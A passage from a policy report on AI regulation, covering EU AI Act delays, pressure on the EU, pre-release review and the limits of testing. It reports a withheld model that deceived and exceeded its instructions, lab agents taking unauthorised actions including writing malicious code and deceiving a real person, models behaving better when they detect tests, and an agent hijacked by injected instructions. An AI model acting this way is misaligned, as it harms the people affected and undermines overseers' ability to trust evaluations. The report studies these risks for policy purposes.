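| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Left out of the October 2024 launch; arrived at the end of March 2025 | Competition law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Left out of the December 2024 launch; arrived in February 2025 | None specified |

In the first two cases, Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions about the companies' use of personal data. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. Sora also arrived late in the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where the AI Act doesn't apply, so it can't fully explain the delay.

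The dates support the same conclusion. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, after all four products had reached Europe. A company might have delayed a release because it expected those duties, but the regulators and companies involved mostly gave other reasons.

Some developers have used licences to exclude European users. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It told Axios that the problem was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR, not the AI Act. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, withheld rights to the multimodal models from people living in the EU and companies based there. Europeans could still use products that others had built on the models.

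Tencent, a Chinese technology company, excludes the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licences for several of its Hunyuan models. The licences don't give a reason, but privacy law is a plausible one, because all three have strict privacy laws and only the EU had an AI law in force when the exclusions began.

A company that excludes Europeans in a model's licence has chosen to leave the European market, the first choice in Siegmann and Anderljung's account, so it has no compliant version to sell elsewhere. The exclusion also gives Europeans little protection. Anyone can copy a model's weights once they are public, so the licence mainly stops law-abiding companies from building on the model, but someone planning a fraud would ignore it.

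Cases in which a developer withheld a finished model and clearly blamed the AI Act are harder to find, but they could appear now that the Commission can enforce the duties for general-purpose models. Knowing which duty the company couldn't meet, and whether it also withheld the model in countries without that duty, would help show whether the Act was the cause.

### Safety documents that cross borders

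Safety documents spread more easily than product changes. In December 2025 Anthropic published a framework for complying with California's SB 53, and anyone in any country can read it. A European researcher may therefore learn some things about a model from documents published under California law that would have stayed confidential under the EU's Code of Practice, which doesn't require companies to publish their full reports.

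This doesn't prove that SB 53 changed how developers treat users abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, before either law existed, and the legislators behind both laws drew on such commitments. The laws may still matter if a company later wants to weaken or drop its framework, because it can't abandon a legal duty as easily as a voluntary promise.

Publication also reveals little about whether the protections apply everywhere. If a developer runs one set of tests on a model and uses the results for both California and the EU, people in other countries benefit from whatever it fixes. But they don't gain the right to report a failure to California's attorney general or the AI Office and have it investigated.

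### Pressure on the EU before the postponement

Influence also runs towards Brussels. In 2025, as European leaders debated a pause in the AI Act, CEPA's *The Washington Effect* asked whether American deregulation was driving the debate. The record shows both pressure and contact:

- In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned at a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry.
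- In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the draft Code of Practice.
- In August, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.
- In November, the Financial Times reported that EU officials had been in contact with his administration about changes to digital rules, including the AI Act.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements. The timing suggests outside influence, but Europeans had been asking for the same thing. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* notes that Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wanted to pause the main high-risk provisions. To explain the worry about competitiveness, it reports that in a single year American companies produced 40 large foundation models, Chinese companies 15 and EU companies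 three.

In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, called for a two-year pause. The Commission refused at first but changed its position as it became clear that the technical standards would be late, which is the reason given in the final regulation.

The EU's choice of which rules to postpone is better evidence than the dates, and it suggests that American pressure was not decisive. The EU postponed the high-risk requirements, which would have fallen heavily on European makers of machinery and medical devices. It kept the duties for the most capable models, which fall mainly on American companies, and the Commission began enforcing them on schedule in August 2026. Those duties, which are set out in the Code that the US mission attacked, would have been the obvious ones to delay in response to American pressure.

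American companies also gained from the postponement, because they sell high-risk systems too. The threat of tariffs may have made it easier for European politicians to agree to the delay, but the late standards and European industry's demands are enough to explain the decision. There is good evidence of American attempts to influence it, but only weak evidence that they succeeded.

### What Europe could learn about Claude Mythos

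In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to selected organisations to help them fix vulnerabilities. The launch partners it named were all based in the United States. European authorities could read Anthropic's published account of the model and the British institute's test results, but for months they couldn't run the model on their own systems.

Europeans still got some of the benefit. The partners included Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, whose software runs throughout Europe. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its security. Once a maintainer fixes such a flaw, users in any country can install the update.

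Restricted access makes the biggest difference for software that only Europeans use. Suppose a German hospital group runs its own patient records program on Linux. An American partner that used Mythos to check Linux would indirectly help protect the hospitals' servers, but nobody would have used it to check the records program. If a comparable model then became widely available, attackers could examine that program before the hospitals had.

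The AI Act gave European authorities little leverage at first, because the Commission couldn't demand access to any model until August 2026. The Act's main duties also apply only when a developer places its model on the EU market, and a developer that supplies a model only to a few American organisations could argue that it hasn't done so. The AI Office might then receive less information about a model its developer considers too dangerous for general release than about an ordinary one.

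European access therefore depended on decisions by Anthropic and the US government, as ENISA found in June and the British institute in the autumn. American influence is far better documented in these cases than in the EU's postponement, because each restriction followed a specific order or request and eased once the US government changed its position.

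## Does review before release catch what risk tiers miss, and at what cost?

Outside testers have found serious flaws in general-purpose AI products that a law based on intended use would probably have left unexamined. But those tests were voluntary, and in the clearest 2026 case of test results stopping a release, the developer ran the tests itself. The evidence is therefore stronger for testing than for a compulsory government decision on release. Estimates of what such a decision would cost are mostly guesswork, because governments have so far spent little on reviewing frontier models.

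### The argument over compulsory review

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left US think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the most capable models should have to pass an independent safety review, as medicines do, and that a model that fails should stay off the market. Companies can abandon voluntary testing whenever they like. Sexton also argues that the US government already has a veto in practice, but no rules for using it. The June export controls followed a call from another company that had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The officials it called had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities, but the government didn't restrict it.

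Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, sent a letter to the Senate on 16 September. They demanded that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and that models be independently evaluated both before internal use and before release. They don't specify that an official must approve each release, so a law could meet their demands with fines or a power to block releases.

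Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the best-known opponent of requiring federal approval. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, reports that Altman spent a week in June urging lawmakers to reject any such requirement and instead give the Commerce Department more money for testing and more experts on cybersecurity and biological weapons. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, since its own models would need approval. But its June blueprint accepted compulsory testing without a government veto, so the two sides disagree mainly about who decides whether to release a model after testing.

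Delay is the most common objection. Developers release new models every few months, while an agency can take years. Sexton concedes this and cites a sunscreen ingredient that the US drug regulator approved in June 2026, years after Europeans and Asians started using it. He proposes time limits on decisions to block a model and early access for defenders of critical infrastructure, so that the waiting time has some value. Time limits on the review itself would also help, but they raise the same problem as OpenAI's blueprint if the agency lacks the staff to meet them.

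Opponents also fear that a president would use the power to punish a company. Sexton accepts that risk but thinks a statute with published criteria would limit a power that presidents already have. This argument is good if more episodes like the one in June are likely, but weaker if that episode was a one-off, because officials would probably use a permanent veto more often than an improvised one.

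Licensed private reviewers would be more independent of the White House, but Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps for the companies that pay them.

The last main objection is that review protects large companies from competition. If a review cost $2 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend a fifth. Legislators can exempt small developers, but then one of them could release a dangerous model without review. A voluntary system doesn't avoid the problem, since the White House previewed this year's review framework mainly to large companies.

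### How consistent are risk tiers?

There is little direct evidence on whether companies put similar products in the same tier. The EU's high-risk requirements don't apply yet, so few providers have had to defend a classification. Most published criticism analyses the wording of the law. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who objects that the tiers are rigid and that providers largely certify themselves.

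Gasiola and colleagues show how two honest providers could reach different but correct answers from the same facts. If a product harms one user in every 100,000 uses, one provider could report a 0.001 percent chance of harm per use. Another could report that a million people will use the product this year, so about ten will be harmed and the chance of at least one case is almost 100 percent.

A less honest provider could collect very little data, observe no harm and report the probability of harm as zero. Gasiola and colleagues therefore suggest requiring estimates under several definitions of probability.

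Providers must then combine probability with severity. Suppose one product has a 10 percent chance of causing €1,000 of harm, and another has a 0.001 percent chance of causing €10 million. The expected harm is €100 for both, but a regulator who looks at severity first would examine the second much more closely. Gasiola and colleagues think the AI Act implicitly takes this severity-first approach. They also note that money is a poor measure of harm to rights such as free expression.

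Other industries have firmer limits, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant unacceptable and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable.

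Frontier developers mostly set capability thresholds, like those in the EU's Code of Practice. These thresholds don't account for how likely anyone is to use the capability or how much damage they would do. Many developers also judge a new model by how much risk it adds to what already exists, sometimes comparing it with their own last model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that this can let total risk rise gradually. If each model is allowed to be 10 percent riskier than the one before, the tenth successor could be about 2.6 times as risky as the original, even though every model passed.

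The lack of an agreed limit on acceptable danger weakens pre-release review as much as it weakens risk tiers. An outside examiner can measure a model's behavior more independently than its developer can, but still has to decide how much danger is too much.

### A proposal to put a number on acceptable risk

In April 2026, Levy and Perl published a possible remedy, a framework that separates the political decision about how much risk is acceptable from the technical test of whether a product stays within that limit.

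In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must work. In the second, a tester estimates the system's failure rate from a sample and calculates an upper limit for the true rate. The system gets a certificate only if that upper limit is no higher than the acceptable rate. The tester needs the system's answers and confidence scores but not access to the model's internals.

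Software that looks for blocked arteries on brain scans is a convenient example. The authority might accept a 2 percent failure rate under the image noise that ordinary hospital scanners produce. The tester would then:

1. draw a random sample of scans that the software reads correctly;
2. make many slightly noisier copies of each scan;
3. record how confident the software is in its most likely wrong answer for each copy;
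4. check that these confidence scores follow a bell curve, and use the curve to estimate how often the wrong answer would win;
5. average the estimates over all the scans and add a safety margin.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics. For a 1 percent chance of wrongly certifying the software, the margin is √(ln 100 ÷ 2n), where n is the number of scans. If the average failure rate in the sample is 0.5 percent, the results are:

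| Scans in the sample | Safety margin | Upper limit on the failure rate | Certificate at 2 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.52 points | 2.02% | No |
| 20,000 | 1.07 points | 1.57% | Yes |
| 100,000 | 0.48 points | 0.98% | Yes |

The software is equally good in all three rows, but the tester has more evidence in the later ones. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could deny certificates to systems that are safe enough. If each of the 10,000 scans were scored pass or fail and 50 failed, an exact calculation would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 0.7 percent, well below the 2 percent allowed.

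The method becomes impractical for very strict limits. Levy and Perl give the example of an automatic braking system held to aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they didn't test a real system or calculate the sample it would need. If the limit were one failure per billion images, the formula would require about 2.3 × 10^18 images without a failure. An exact pass-or-fail calculation would still require 4.6 billion.

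The evidence for the method is promising but comes from small systems. On aviation networks of 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1 percent of the exact answer. For language models given text with random typing errors, the confidence scores often didn't follow a bell curve, which the method needs to guarantee its estimates. The estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth in one exhaustive check. Levy helped develop the underlying tools, so independent trials would be useful.

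A certificate of this kind covers ordinary variation in the inputs, but not deliberate attacks, unfairness or situations outside the agreed range. A hiring tool that ranked women lower every time could still pass, because its answers would be stable. For a frontier model, the main worry is someone who tries thousands of prompts until one works, and random sampling can easily miss that prompt. The framework therefore suits narrow products in the high-risk tier better than the models that most proposals for pre-release review cover.

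### What testing has caught

The most detailed account of government testing is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The UK AI Security Institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, two months before the release of ChatGPT Agent and three months before GPT-5. The teams met about once a week. The institute found weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the institute tried again. The institute reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, how it enforced its usage rules and how it trained its filters.

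The work continued through both launches, and OpenAI doesn't date each fix, so some may have come after release. The institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but it made its best-known finding, two new security flaws, while testing the released version. At first its experts thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws. They then combined the flaws with a trick that hijacks an AI agent through malicious instructions, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

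Use-based tiers would probably have missed these problems in a general assistant, and the EU's separate tier for the most capable models doesn't require government testing. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic published a similar account at the same time. The accounts come mainly from companies that chose to cooperate, so they are weak evidence of how testing would go with an unwilling one.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied,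 cheated, and accessed apps*).

OpenAI gave up a valuable release without an order from a regulator, which suggests that self-assessment can work. But the company set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, and outsiders can't tell how close its other models came to failing. A government review might have missed the problem, because the US benchmark for choosing which models to review measures cyber skills, and a model can deceive its users without being unusually good at hacking.

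Outside reviewers have also examined companies' reasoning about risk, as when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report on the dangers of its models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim that catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model's pursuit of goals its developer didn't intend) was unlikely as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because its safeguards or training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

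This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

METR had much more private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). It again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

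A verdict of "pass" alone would have hidden these disagreements. If the risk is low only because the models are limited, the next model could need a very different judgement even with the same safeguards from the developer. Reviews can also improve what developers publish. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

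### When models behave differently under test

A behavioural test is useful only if the model would behave the same way in ordinary use. Models can sometimes detect signs that a scenario is artificial and then behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes.

The error can be large. If a model deceives its user in 2 percent of real tasks but in only 0.1 percent of tests, an examiner who runs 1,000 tests would expect to see one deception instead of 20. More tests of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because they would only estimate the rate in tests more precisely. A statistical certificate would have the same problem.

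A model that recognizes it is being tested may hold back, so its failure to break into a test network is less reliable evidence than a success would be. Results can also change with small differences in wording, which in one study cited by Levy and Perl switched leading language models between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, criticizes plans for outside auditing more broadly. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on a company's safety benchmark may only show that training taught the model to do well on it. An auditor can check that a company followed its procedure, but this gives little assurance if nobody knows whether the procedure works. This is a strong objection to setting a passing score for loss-of-control risk,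 but it matters less for cyber and biological skills, which testers can demonstrate more directly.

Testing can also cause harm. In one exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs of a fictional hacking scenario. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, according to The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*. One agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to trick a real person into running it. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute has responded by building tighter internet access controls and live monitoring that should block such actions. A law that required more testing would also need to require secure facilities for it.

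### Harm before release and changes after it

A review just before release comes too late to prevent harm that a model does earlier, such as the attacks on outside organisations during testing in the summer of 2026. Companies also use unreleased models internally. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an analysis of Anthropic's August report, notes that the company's most capable model in July was "Model 2", which it used only internally and which was slightly more capable than Mythos 5.

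Anthropic considers its own use of its models more likely than customers' use to cause catastrophic harm from misalignment. The public release date is a poor time to start a review for this danger.

Anthropic has a process for reviewing models before internal use, but no law requires government approval at that point. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, has criticised the company's separate legal compliance framework for having no binding provisions on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays the criticism and a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when methods change quickly, but it also lets the company relax its own rules under commercial pressure.

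One alternative is to review the whole company at regular intervals. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents working inside the four companies. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR called periodic assessment "much more promising" for misalignment than reviewing one model at its public launch. METR carries out such assessments, so it isn't neutral, but its reasoning fits the summer's incidents.

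Regular reviews also leave gaps between visits. If METR visited every three months and a company started using a new model the day after a visit, the model could run for almost three months without an outside check. A duty to report major new internal uses would shorten that time.

A single review also can't find problems that arise or are discovered later. Developers update their models, customers connect them to new tools, and attackers invent new methods. The Fable 5 workaround and CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent both emerged after release. OpenAI concluded from its work with the two governments that continuing collaboration can be more valuable than one-off tests before a launch. This conclusion suits OpenAI, which opposes approval, but the fixes the company describes support it. Continuing tests can't undo every harm, though, since a developer can't recall weights it has published.

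### Capacity and cost

CAISI has a budget of $15 million, which Sexton considers too small to assess models systematically. He wants at least $100 million a year, as does the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump.

As a rough estimate, the five developers with CAISI agreements would release about 149 models a year if they all released them as often as Google did this autumn. Divided evenly, CAISI's whole budget would provide about $100,000 per model, and a $100 million budget would provide about $670,000. If only a quarter of the releases needed a full review, the amounts would be about $400,000 and $2.7 million. These sums would have to cover staff, computing power and secure facilities, as well as all of CAISI's other work.

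The EU's AI Office had little more than one safety specialist for each company it questioned in its first month with enforcement powers. Pour Demain set a target of 160 staff, but it campaigns for stronger AI oversight and so has a reason to aim high.

Existing notified bodies in the EU still have more than a year to apply for designation under the AI Act, so their current number is a poor measure of review capacity. A shortage of these bodies would first affect makers of medical devices and some biometric systems.

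Estimates of companies' costs are old and come from interested parties. The Commission's original forecast and the study it commissioned give a range of €60,000 to €170,000 in added costs for a high-risk system that costs €1 million to develop. The Commission had reason to prefer the lower figure because it was promoting its own law, while companies that want the law weakened have reason to prefer a higher one. Actual costs won't be clear until the requirements apply.

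For a frontier model, delay could cost far more than the tests. Suppose a 30-day review costs a developer and its customers $100 million in lost revenue and benefits. The review would be worth the delay if it lowered the chance of an incident causing $10 billion in damage by more than one percentage point. Neither Altman nor Sexton has a reliable way to estimate that reduction, because no country has yet required frontier models to pass a review focused on catastrophic risks.
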